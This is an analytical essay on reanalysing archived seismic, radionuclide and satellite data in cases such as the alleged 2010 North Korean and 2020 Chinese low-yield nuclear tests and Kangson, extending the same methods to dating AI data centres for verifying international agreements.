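A particle station draws air through a filter, and a detector counts the gamma rays from it. A xenon station collects xenon gas instead. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) describes a xenon analyser that passes air over charcoal for 12 hours, spends about seven hours extracting the xenon and then counts its radiation for another 11 hours.

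Both kinds of station leave behind a spectrum, a tally of how many rays the detector registered at each energy. Each isotope emits rays at its own energies, which appear in the spectrum as peaks. Years later, an analyst can measure the peaks again, correct for a flaw in the detector or look for an isotope that nobody had considered. The analyst can't sharpen a faint peak by counting for longer, because the short-lived atoms have decayed. Some isotopes caught on filters last a little longer. Cerium-141 has a half-life of 32.5 days, so a laboratory can still find it some months after the event.

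Besides the spectrum, the analyst needs a description of the detector's materials and shape to make the corrections, and weather records so a computer model can work out where the sampled air had been.

Ratios between isotopes are more informative than amounts, because the wind dilutes two isotopes of the same gas equally. Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.14 hours and xenon-133 one of 5.24 days. If nothing is adding to either isotope, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 halves every 9.86 hours, so a ratio of 4 today would have been about 630 three days ago.

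Barium-140 and the lanthanum-140 into which it decays make another clock. If the sample starts as pure barium, the ratio of lanthanum activity to barium activity (decays per second) after t days is

R = 1.15 × (1 − e^(−0.359t)).

The ratio reaches 0.35 after one day and 0.96 after five. It rises only from 1.09 to 1.11 between the eighth and ninth days, so it is useful as a clock for about a week.

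### North Korea, 2010

In May 2010, four stations near North Korea picked up radioactive xenon or its decay products. At Geojin, just south of the border in South Korea, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 was about 4 on 13 May, after staying below 0.55 since 2007. Takasaki in Japan recorded a surge of xenon-133 from 15 May. A filter station on Okinawa detected barium-140 and lanthanum-140 for a week, and one at Ussuriysk in Russia detected lanthanum-140 at roughly a tenth of the Okinawa concentration.

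Experts who saw the isotope measurements at the time couldn't explain them, according to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*. Lars-Erik De Geer, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, then spent a year comparing the measurements with South Korean reports and weather records. He concluded that North Korea had carried out two small nuclear tests, in April and May 2010, with yields of 50 to 200 tons.

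De Geer's main evidence was the barium, which comes from xenon-140. Xenon-140 is a gas with a half-life of only 13.6 seconds, so it must have reached the open air almost at once. The stations found none of the iodine or tellurium that a reactor accident or above-ground explosion usually releases. De Geer inferred that an explosion had driven the xenon out of the nuclear fuel within seconds and that the surrounding rock had trapped nearly everything else.

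Laboratories later remeasured the filters and found traces of cerium-141, whose parent gas, xenon-141, has a half-life of 1.73 seconds. After ten seconds, about 2% of the xenon-141 remains, compared with about 60% of the xenon-140, so the proportions on the filter show how long the gas took to escape. De Geer put the delay at just under ten seconds in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015).

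He also considered reactors. An ordinary power reactor would produce a xenon ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 at most. A research reactor that runs in very short bursts could produce a high enough ratio, but about 100,000 times too little gas.

The date depended heavily on one correction. When a lanthanum atom decays, it often emits two gamma rays together, and if both hit the detector, it registers a single ray of higher energy. De Geer calculated that the Okinawa detector therefore missed about a fifth of the lanthanum rays he was counting. With the correction, he dated the explosion to 10 or 11 May. Without it, the earliest possible time would have been 14:00 on 13 May, about three hours after his estimate of when the Geojin station began collecting its xenon. A later analyst who had the spectrum but not the detector's dimensions could easily have ruled out a common source.

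The Geojin data were harder to explain. De Geer worked from two concentrations that a South Korean member of parliament had announced, and estimated the collection hours, the uncertainties and the limits on undetected isotopes from his experience with similar instruments. A single explosion on the date he proposed should have left a clear amount of xenon-133m, an excited form of xenon-133, but the station had apparently found none. He therefore proposed that an earlier test in the same chamber had left behind gas that could explain the mismatch. North Korea had announced on 12 May that it had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, which suggested a date for the earlier test.

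The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis called this scenario extraordinarily artificial in *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (The National Interest). De Geer eventually described it as his biggest mistake for his credibility, though he still thought it had been a valid hypothesis. By then he had a simpler account, given in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (De Geer, 2013). He had returned to the problem because his two methods of dating barely agreed. As a cavity cools after an explosion, antimony and tellurium can condense into the rock before they decay into xenon. The two xenon isotopes form at different speeds, so this early loss changes the ratio between them. With that effect included, one explosion in May was enough to explain the measurements. He also widened the range of likely times to between the morning of 10 May and the afternoon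 of 12 May.

Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, modelled the transport of the isotopes from candidate sources and, according to De Geer, found no convincing alternative to a test. The Austrian meteorologist Gerhard Wotawa also modelled the air's path and found that releases from the North Korean test site fitted the arrival of the gas at all four stations. The fit requires most of the longer-lived xenon to have come out about 30 hours after the explosion, perhaps because workers ventilated the tunnel before going back in, though nobody has independent evidence that they did.

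### Searching the stored seismic data

De Geer had acknowledged that no seismic station had reported a suspicious event, and cited an estimate that a well-coupled explosion (one packed tightly into rock) of up to about 50 tons could escape detection outside North Korea. Schaff and colleagues thought the limit on the dates he proposed was far lower. They searched five days of archived data, from 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May 2010, recorded at a station in Mudanjiang, northeastern China, about 370 km from the test site.

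They used template matching, with 200-second recordings of the 2006 and 2009 tests as templates. As a check, they ran the 2006 template over the recording of the 2009 test, and it scored 0.20, nearly ten times the average background score. On the five days in question, no score exceeded 0.07, about seven times the background. Five days at 20 measurements a second allow over eight million comparisons, so some scores that high should occur by chance. The two templates' highest scores were also always at least 41 seconds apart, whereas a real explosion should have made both peak at almost the same moment.

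From these scores they calculated that no explosion near the test site on 10 or 11 May could have exceeded about magnitude 1.4, or about 0.15 tons by their relation between magnitude and yield. They settled on a more cautious limit of about one ton, which they could compare with real explosions. In 1998 scientists had set off ten chemical charges of one to two tons between North Korea and the station. Some of the signals were visible to the naked eye, but the standard detector missed five of the ten, so a one-ton limit probably needs template matching. That limit applies only close to the earlier explosions. For a test elsewhere in northeastern North Korea, they put the limit at a local magnitude of about 2.

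### Rating a past date and rating a network

The 50-ton and one-ton figures partly measure different things. Anyone rating a monitoring network has to predict what it will detect at any future time. They can count only on stations that someone is obliged to keep running and on methods that analysts can apply routinely to several hundred events a day, and they have to allow for noisy days and broken instruments.

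An analyst examining a past date knows how noisy it was and which stations were working. The analyst can use the most sensitive recording from any of them, including stations outside the treaty network, and can spend weeks on a few hours of data. Schaff and colleagues cite an estimate that on the day of the 2006 test the treaty network could detect events at the test site down to slightly below magnitude 3. The Mudanjiang station lowered that threshold to 2.55. By the relation they used, these thresholds correspond to yields of about 20 and 5 tons, both well above their own limit for the five days in 2010.

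This matters for deterrence because a tester can look up the network's official detection threshold before acting but can't know which other recordings will survive. A test planned to stay below that threshold may be well above the one that later applies to it. This advantage depends on open archives. Mudanjiang belongs to a federation whose members agree to share their data freely, and roughly a hundred other stations in and around the Korean peninsula had recordings that Schaff and colleagues did not use.

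A limit on a past date also applies only to the period searched. Their search covered data only up to midnight Universal Time at the end of 11 May, because De Geer had put the explosion on the 10th or 11th. In 2015 two other seismologists, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, reported a nuclear explosion at 00:08:45 on 12 May, less than nine minutes after the searched period ended.

### The signal of 12 May

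Zhang and Wen used seven stations along the Chinese border, some four times closer to the test site than Mudanjiang. They estimated a magnitude of 1.44 and a yield of about 2.9 tons. The relation that Schaff and colleagues used would give a yield of about 0.2 tons for the same magnitude, though the two groups may not have measured magnitude on the same scale.

Sean Ford and William Walter, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, confirmed that there was a signal. They argued that either the yield was below one ton or Zhang and Wen had the location wrong by several kilometres. They also found a similar signal from the area on 6 June 2010, when no station reported unusual isotopes, which suggests that small events there need not be nuclear tests. In 2017 Won-Young Kim, Paul Richards and David Schaff, who had made the 2012 search, published *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in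 North Korea* with Karl Koch. They compared the event's pressure waves with its sideways-shaking waves and concluded that it looked like an earthquake.

Even if they were right, an earthquake can't produce barium-140. A decoupled test, set off in a cavity to weaken its seismic signal, could still explain the isotopes, and De Geer thought the rapid escape of gas pointed to one. An explosion in a cavity melts less rock, so more of its energy builds pressure that pushes gas through cracks. Wotawa's model implies a delayed release equivalent to about 20 tons of fission yield, which would be a minimum for the whole explosion. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the US National Academies estimated in 2012 that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 20 to 40 tons could then have looked like one ton or less. De Geer's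 preferred figure of about 100 tons is harder to reconcile with the seismic data, because an apparent yield below one ton would require a reduction by a factor of more than 100, and the greatest on record, in salt, is 70.

The other evidence adds little. The North Korean announcement seems too early for an explosion on 12 May, but sources disagree about when it appeared. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) reports that news of it first appeared more than seven hours before the time Zhang and Wen gave for the explosion. De Geer relied on a Reuters journalist who saw it arrive around midnight, minutes before that time. The same article found satellite images of the site before and after the event inconclusive.

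Reanalysis has therefore ruled out a well-coupled test of more than about a ton near the site on the five days that De Geer first proposed, and made a test of 100 tons or more doubtful. It has not identified the source of the isotopes. A similar case might be harder to resolve today because reactors add to the radioactive background. Lewis warned in The National Interest that a planned isotope-producing reactor in South Korea would have masked the traces of North Korea's 2013 test.

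### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary at the US State Department, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory to the test-ban treaty.

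DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave more details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Universal Time, about 720 km away at Lop Nur, the site of China's past tests. Yeaw called it "a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He had looked at additional data since then and considered the event inconsistent with an earthquake or mining blasts (Reuters, 2026).

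The accusation came more than five years after the event, and the US government hasn't explained what changed. Lori Dengler, writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guessed that machine learning had made it easier to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 might have provided signatures to compare with the 2020 data. Either explanation would make this a clear case of reanalysis, but both are speculation. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

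The United States is still collecting such reference signals. It set off another underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the explosion to the kind of test that China allegedly conducted. Analysts could compare the explosion's signal with recordings from 2020.

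### One explosion or two events

On 6 February the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network, reported no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and added that later analyses had not changed this (quoted in Rodgers and Bermudez). On 17 February CTBTO (2026) described two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 on 22 June. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test, so the CTBTO couldn't assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first might have thought that the network had recorded nothing.

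Interpretations of the two signals differ. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from SWP, a Berlin research institute that advises the German government, first describes two distinct explosions, then attributes the second signal to the collapse of the cavity after a decoupled test. It states that such a signature fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. According to a summary of a *Science* news story in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, the signals could have come from an explosion followed by a collapse or from two ordinary earthquakes.

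The collapse theory has some problems. The two positions that the CTBTO published are about 59 km apart, but an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should be in the same place. Both positions also lie roughly 100 km from where China tested underground before 1996. Positions for such weak signals can be wrong by tens of kilometres, so neither fact rules out a test. But a collapse within seconds is a little hard to reconcile with efficient decoupling, which depends on the rock around the cavity staying largely intact.

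The Norwegian institute NORSAR, which had searched for North Korean tests in old recordings, also found the signal at 9:18. Its pressure waves were strong relative to its sideways-shaking waves, as they would be for an explosion. But NORSAR seismologist Ben Dando told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and recorded at a single station, so a natural event remained possible. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. At least on the public evidence, its caution seems more justified than the certainty of either Yeaw or SWP, because a small earthquake can send unusually strong pressure waves towards one station.

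### How large it could have been

Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a yield of 10 tons by the relation that Schaff and colleagues used for North Korea, and SWP attributes the same figure to the State Department. An error of 0.3 magnitude units, which would be unsurprising at a single station, would put the yield between about four and 25 tons, and any larger figure assumes decoupling.

| Estimate | If the explosion was well coupled | If it was in a cavity | Assumption about the cavity |
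|---|---|---|---|
| SWP | 10 tons | at least 200–400 tons | apparent yield reduced 20 to 40 times |
| Dando, quoted by Brumfiel | perhaps tens of tons | hundreds of tons, perhaps a kiloton | a large cavity, no factor given |
| Highest reduction on record, applied to 10 tons | 10 tons | 700 tons | a salt dome, as in Liang's account |

The sources also disagree about the rock at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and therefore geologically suited to decoupling. Liang writes that China's tests there took place in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well. A dry lake bed at the surface doesn't necessarily mean there is thick salt at the depth of a test, so the lower decoupling factor seems safer unless someone produces evidence of such a deposit.

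SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is close to circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion took place in a cavity, and the main reason to assume a cavity is the suspicion of a secret nuclear test. Without that assumption, the recordings also fit an ordinary 10-ton chemical blast.

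Kitov notes that gas from an explosion in hard rock can seep out through cracks, so isotopes might reveal a test even if a cavity hid its seismic signal. No radionuclide evidence from June 2020 is publicly known. If the stored spectra and wind records for that period are complete, somebody could still search them as De Geer did. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence against a test, however, because nobody detected xenon from North Korea's 4.6-kiloton test in 2009.

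### The rerun and the satellite images

Kitov reprocessed the treaty network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, covering a large area around Lop Nur. He used 76 known events as templates and set the software to allow about one detection a minute at each station. Combining the detections from different stations gave 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June.

Kitov doesn't list the candidates' times and places, so his paper doesn't show whether any of them matches the alleged test at 9:18. He reports that 20 of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, mostly in places with a history of activity, and suspects mining and other industry as the cause. If those 20 were spread randomly over the same hours of the three days, there would be only a 2–3% chance of one falling within a minute of 9:18. Publishing the full list would therefore be informative, and it would take little effort.

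A missing match would be less informative. Kitov drew his 76 templates from the official bulletin's events since 2003, so none was a Chinese nuclear test, and he spaced them about 1.5 degrees apart. A test far from any of them could have gone unnoticed. An analyst still needs to review the 30 candidates, and his paper is a preprint.

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, searched several geological databases for other traces and found no event at Lop Nur that day. The databases contained neither of the small events at 9:18. The nearest recorded event was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away, at 10:38. Kitov found the same earthquake in the official bulletin, with a magnitude of 3.87, and thought it too strong to be the alleged test.

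They also compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But two images can't show what happened in the 91 days between them, the test could have been in another part of a very large site, and a small explosion deep in a tunnel might not alter the surface. Later images show new tunnels and other construction at Lop Nur, though SWP points out that there has been similar work at the American and Russian test sites.

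China calls the accusation completely groundless. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman described it as a "fabrication of pretexts" for renewed American testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October. China does have a motive to test, since it has conducted far fewer tests than the United States, which has conducted more than 1,000. Liang and SWP count 45 Chinese tests, while Rodgers and Bermudez give 64 and don't explain the difference.

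No peer-reviewed analysis of the 2020 event is known, but there is one of a larger event close to the site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that its recordings resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of China's old nuclear tests. But that event had a magnitude of 4.8, so its waves were about 100 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event, and many more stations could record them clearly.

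Later analysis has established that something small happened at about the alleged time, but the public record still doesn't show that it was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force.

### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a flash because the expanding shock wave briefly hides the fireball. But the satellite's two light sensors recorded different brightnesses for the second flash. In 1980 a panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. They thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

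Wright and De Geer re-examined the case in two articles in *Science & Global Security*, in 2017 and 2018. In the first, they used declassified documents and newer knowledge of space dust to argue that most debris from an impact would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. They also argued that readings from the same satellite's sensors had also failed to match during the second flash of confirmed nuclear explosions, although the mismatch had begun later in those. In the second, they considered underwater sound recordings and iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep. They found the iodine consistent with fallout from a test in the southern Indian Ocean.

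These articles weaken the panel's main reason for doubt, and several independent kinds of evidence now point towards a test. But the sound recordings were still classified, so Wright and De Geer had to rely on letters and reports describing them. Other researchers can't repeat the original analysis or apply a better method to the recordings. A test is the more likely explanation, but the reanalysis hasn't confirmed it and provides even less evidence about who would have been responsible. Many have suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help, but no government has admitted to a test.

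### Soviet yields in the 1980s

Reanalysis can also help the accused. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, a delay SWP attributes to mutual distrust and allegations of cheating. In the meantime, each side conducted about 300 more underground tests. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests had probably violated the limit.

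The dispute was over how to convert the explosions' seismic magnitudes into yields, not over whether the explosions had happened. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock at depth absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produces a larger magnitude at distant stations. Many seismologists estimated the difference at about 0.35 magnitude units. With that difference, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would look like one of about 440 kilotons to someone who used the Nevada relation unchanged. US officials corrected for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

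The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet test yields in 1986. Two years later the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence and found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. That same year, each country let the other's scientists measure the yield of an explosion at its test site, so the Americans could measure a Soviet test directly in Kazakhstan. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many earlier tests, which seismologists could compare with recordings they had kept since the 1960s.

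The corrections left little support for the accusation of systematic cheating. They couldn't prove that every test had stayed below 150 kilotons, because estimates from seismic waves alone were still uncertain by tens of per cent, so a test slightly over the limit could look the same as one slightly under it.

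## Old satellite images searched again

Satellite images helped little at Lop Nur, where analysts searched two pictures taken 91 days apart for the effects of a small underground explosion. Such images are more useful for detecting large construction projects, which take months or years and are hard to hide from above.

A search of old images usually begins when a bombing, an informant or a news report reveals roughly where to look. The analyst then puts every stored image of the place in date order. If a field is empty on 1 March and has foundations on 1 June, construction began between those dates. If the analyst takes the midpoint as the start date, the error is at most half the gap, or 46 days.

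It is harder to tell what a building is for. A large substation suggests that the building uses a lot of electricity, snow melting early on the roof suggests heat inside, and frequent lorries suggest deliveries. A uranium enrichment plant might show all of these signs, but so might an ordinary factory.

An analyst who doesn't know where to look can instead have a computer compare the whole archive with an example of what he wants to find. As with template matching on seismic recordings, he needs a reasonably good example and has to allow for accidental matches.

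### The bombed building in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a site in eastern Syria, and neither government would say what had been there. Albright and Brannan (2007) looked for the site in a commercial satellite image of a long stretch of the Euphrates, taken on 10 August, before the raid. After an extensive search, described in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, they found a tall building about 780 metres from the river and a pump station on the bank. They thought the building might house a reactor under construction and that the pumps might supply its cooling water.

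They published this on 23 October. Within days the imaging company GeoEye released a picture of the same place from its archive, dated 16 September 2003. According to JTA's *Alleged Syrian reactor in 2003 photo* (2007), the image showed a large building already under construction, although early reports had suggested that the project was just beginning when Israel attacked.

Analysts had images of the reactor before they recognised it. A senior US intelligence official said that American analysts had studied the site closely almost from the start but couldn't tell whether it was a nuclear danger, as Taipei Times (2007) reported. A picture of a square building near a river fits many explanations, and the raid made a reactor a much more likely one.

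American officials later expressed high confidence that the building had been a reactor and medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, they were less confident that it was meant for a weapons programme, because they had no evidence of a plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel. No image of the roof could have answered any of these questions. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, partly because its inspectors had found uranium particles at the site.

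Syria had meanwhile put up a larger building there, with sides of about 60 metres, compared with 47 for the earlier one. Its purpose "cannot be discerned from the satellite imagery", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction at Syrian Site* (2008).

### Kangson

In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment site "believed to be called Kangsong". A team led by Jeffrey Lewis then found a candidate site near Pyongyang, and on 13 July a journalist confirmed the location with US intelligence sources, according to the Middlebury Institute, where Lewis works.

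38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) uses older satellite images to date the start of the building's construction to 2001, and reports foundation work by April 2002. The building had stood for well over a decade before the public heard of it. But the images show only when it was built, so if North Korea installed centrifuges there, it could have done so soon after the roof went on or many years later.

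Analysts disagreed about the building's purpose for years. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) pointed to regular visits by lorries, which could have carried uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. But lorries regularly visit most industrial sites. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location and other circumstances suggested a different use, and noted that intelligence agencies had watched the site for more than ten years without settling the matter. When builders added an extension in early 2024, the walls were visible until the roof covered them. The rooms were too small for a centrifuge hall and looked more like stores, workshops or offices, according to 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024).

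In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting an enrichment plant, without naming it. Lewis compared the columns and side rooms in the photographs with a satellite image of Kangson from August 2002, when the interior was still visible from above. He concluded that Kim had probably visited Kangson, though another expert thought it was a different site, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*. By June 2025 the head of the IAEA was publicly referring to the "Kangson enrichment plant", according to Beyond Parallel, a research project on Korea.

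The 2002 image became much more informative in 2024, when there were photographs to compare it with. A new satellite image could not have replaced it, because by then the roof hid the interior. Even so, a matching layout doesn't show how much uranium North Korea enriched there, or when. A builder who knows about this case can also hide the layout from satellites by putting up the roof, or a large tent, before starting on the interior.

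Analysts can now date construction more precisely because there are more satellites. Beyond Parallel, for example, dates the start of work on a new building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex to mid-December 2024 and the completion of its exterior to early June 2025.

### Following a balloon backwards

The public first noticed a large Chinese balloon over Montana on 1 February 2023, and an American fighter shot it down three days later off South Carolina. Corey Jaskolski, founder of the software company Synthetaic, wondered whether satellites had photographed it on the way. Planet Labs, which has about 200 satellites and photographs nearly all of Earth's land every day, gave him access to its images. He had no satellite picture of the balloon to use as an example, so he drew one, according to Planet Labs' *How we tracked the Chinese balloon in satellite data*.

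Many satellites take red, green and blue exposures a fraction of a second apart, and software then lines them up so that the ground matches. An object that is moving or far above the ground therefore appears as three coloured spots. To search for the balloon, Jaskolski drew three touching coloured circles, like a snowman. His software compared the drawing with images of South Carolina and found the balloon within two minutes.

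The drawing wasn't very accurate. Jaskolski had spaced the circles to allow for the wind, but the real spots were much farther apart because the balloon was so high, he told BizTimes. If a satellite at altitude H moves at speed v, a motionless object at height h appears to cross the ground at roughly

v × h / (H − h).

From a satellite at 500 km moving at 7.6 km a second, a balloon at 20 km appears to move at about 300 metres a second, several times faster than the wind would normally carry it. The software tolerated the error, and the team then had a real example to search with.

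The team traced the balloon's path backwards across the United States, using wind models and social media sightings to decide which images to search. They lost track of it over Alaska, so they loaded about 60 terabytes of images covering seven days and much of East Asia, and found it again on 20 January over the Philippine Sea. The earliest of their 12 detections was from 15 January, 25 km off the Chinese island of Hainan.

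In all, the software searched images covering about twice the Earth's land area. If it had compared the example with each square kilometre separately, it would have made about 300 million comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would have produced about 300 false matches. The team could use the wind models to check whether a match lay where the balloon could plausibly have been, and a person also judged the candidates. Both companies had products to sell, and their account doesn't include the number of false matches.

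The track showed that the balloon passed south of Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, not over it as people had claimed. But it couldn't establish where the balloon took off or what it was for. Planet found a possible launch site on Hainan, 116 km from the first detection, but no image of the launch. China said the balloon was for weather research, while a US official said its antennas were clearly for gathering intelligence, according to Boing Boing's *U.S. tracked Chinese spy balloon from takeoff* (2023). Michigan Public (2023) reported that US officials also came to suspect that wind had blown the balloon off a course towards Guam and Hawaii, but the track couldn't confirm the intended course.

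The US military had followed the balloon from soon after its launch, so it probably learned little from the search. For everyone else, the search reconstructed the balloon's journey from satellite images taken for other purposes. Synthetaic later worked with the BBC's *Panorama* programme on earlier flights, including a suspected balloon photographed from Taiwan in September 2021, according to Taiwan News.

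### Dating data centres

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant because its owner has usually announced it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, starts from announcements, news and building permits and then uses satellite images to check what exists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

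Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To estimate power, Epoch buys sharper images and counts the cooling units. Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the cooling limits how many of them can run. The calculation is:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

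The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch thinks 80% of its figures for computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model using the same data, so this isn't an independent test. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building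 of that size.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026. Epoch counts the first building as operational from 11 June 2025, because an image from that day shows coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans. The streaks probably appear because the spinning blades move between exposures, the same effect that split the balloon into coloured spots. The previous image listed for that building, from 24 February, showed it structurally complete, so it may have begun operating up to 107 days before 11 June. In March 2026 Epoch saw water vapour above the first building's towers but none above another building's, and inferred that the other building was not yet running at full capacity.

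By August 2026 Epoch estimated the site's computer power at 170 megawatts. The usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. Epoch's estimate of computing capacity, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, is less certain because Epoch also had to infer which Huawei chips were inside and how full the racks were.

Images can also be used to check a developer's claims. In April 2025 the company Khazna said it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion around August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The company may have meant something different by "steel structures". Equipment counts are harder to dispute.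 According to the same report, aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, while the company's permits covered 15. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12.

### Why the computing stays hidden

If an agreement banned training runs above a certain size, a verifier might want to know whether one had taken place at Horinger in the summer of 2025. The first building had the computing capacity of about 19,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch's figures. At their theoretical peak, these could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of the time at about 10²⁵ operations, so the building could have hosted one of that size even at a fraction of its peak.

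But the chips could also have spent those 100 days answering customers' questions. Either way, they would have drawn electricity and given off heat under the same roof, and the fans would look much the same even in a sharper image. The verifier would need evidence from inside the data centre, such as its logs.

Old images are better at ruling things out. If a site was still bare ground in January, nobody trained a model there that month, even if the developer says otherwise. If a declared site could supply only a tenth of the computing that a known model needed, the developer must have used other computers too. Images taken before the roof went on may also show the layout, as at Kangson, and an analyst could use it to estimate how many rows of racks the hall would hold.

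Heat could provide better evidence of when a building was running. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for finding concealed data centres, but note that a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in pixels as small as 3.5 metres. A long series of such images might show that activity in a building had suddenly increased a lot, but not what the activity was.

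### Gaps in the pictures

The amount of detail in a satellite image depends mainly on how much ground each pixel covers. The table compares the destroyed Syrian building with one of the cooling fans in Omaha.

| Size of one pixel on the ground | Pixels across the 47-metre building | Pixels across the 5.5-metre fan | Use for dating a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres (Sentinel-2) | about 5 | less than 1 | cleared land and large roofs |
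| 3.5 metres (HotSat-2, heat) | about 13 | 1 to 2 | heat from whole buildings |
| 50 centimetres | 94 | 11 | generators, substations and cooling towers |
| 30 centimetres | about 157 | about 18 | smaller fans on individual cooling units |

Sharp images are also much rarer. Sentinel-2 photographs most land every few days and Planet nearly every day, but the satellites that take the sharpest pictures cover a small area at a time, usually one that a customer has requested. Epoch lists only seven high-resolution images of Horinger. If nobody was interested in a remote place at the time, the archive may lack sharp images of it for years at a stretch.

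Cloud lengthens the gaps between usable images. If it hid a site on 70% of passes, independently each time, a satellite that passed daily would have about a 3% chance of getting no clear view in ten days, and one that passed every five days would have a 49% chance. Cloudy days tend to come together, so the daily satellite's chance of getting no clear view would be somewhat higher than 3%.

Outsiders depend heavily on tips because searching large areas is expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set of images covering all of Syria would cost about $2.8 million, and somebody would still have to examine it. Machine search reduces the labour, but a data centre is harder to detect than a balloon over the sea because it resembles other industrial buildings. The federation describes automatic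 detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual.

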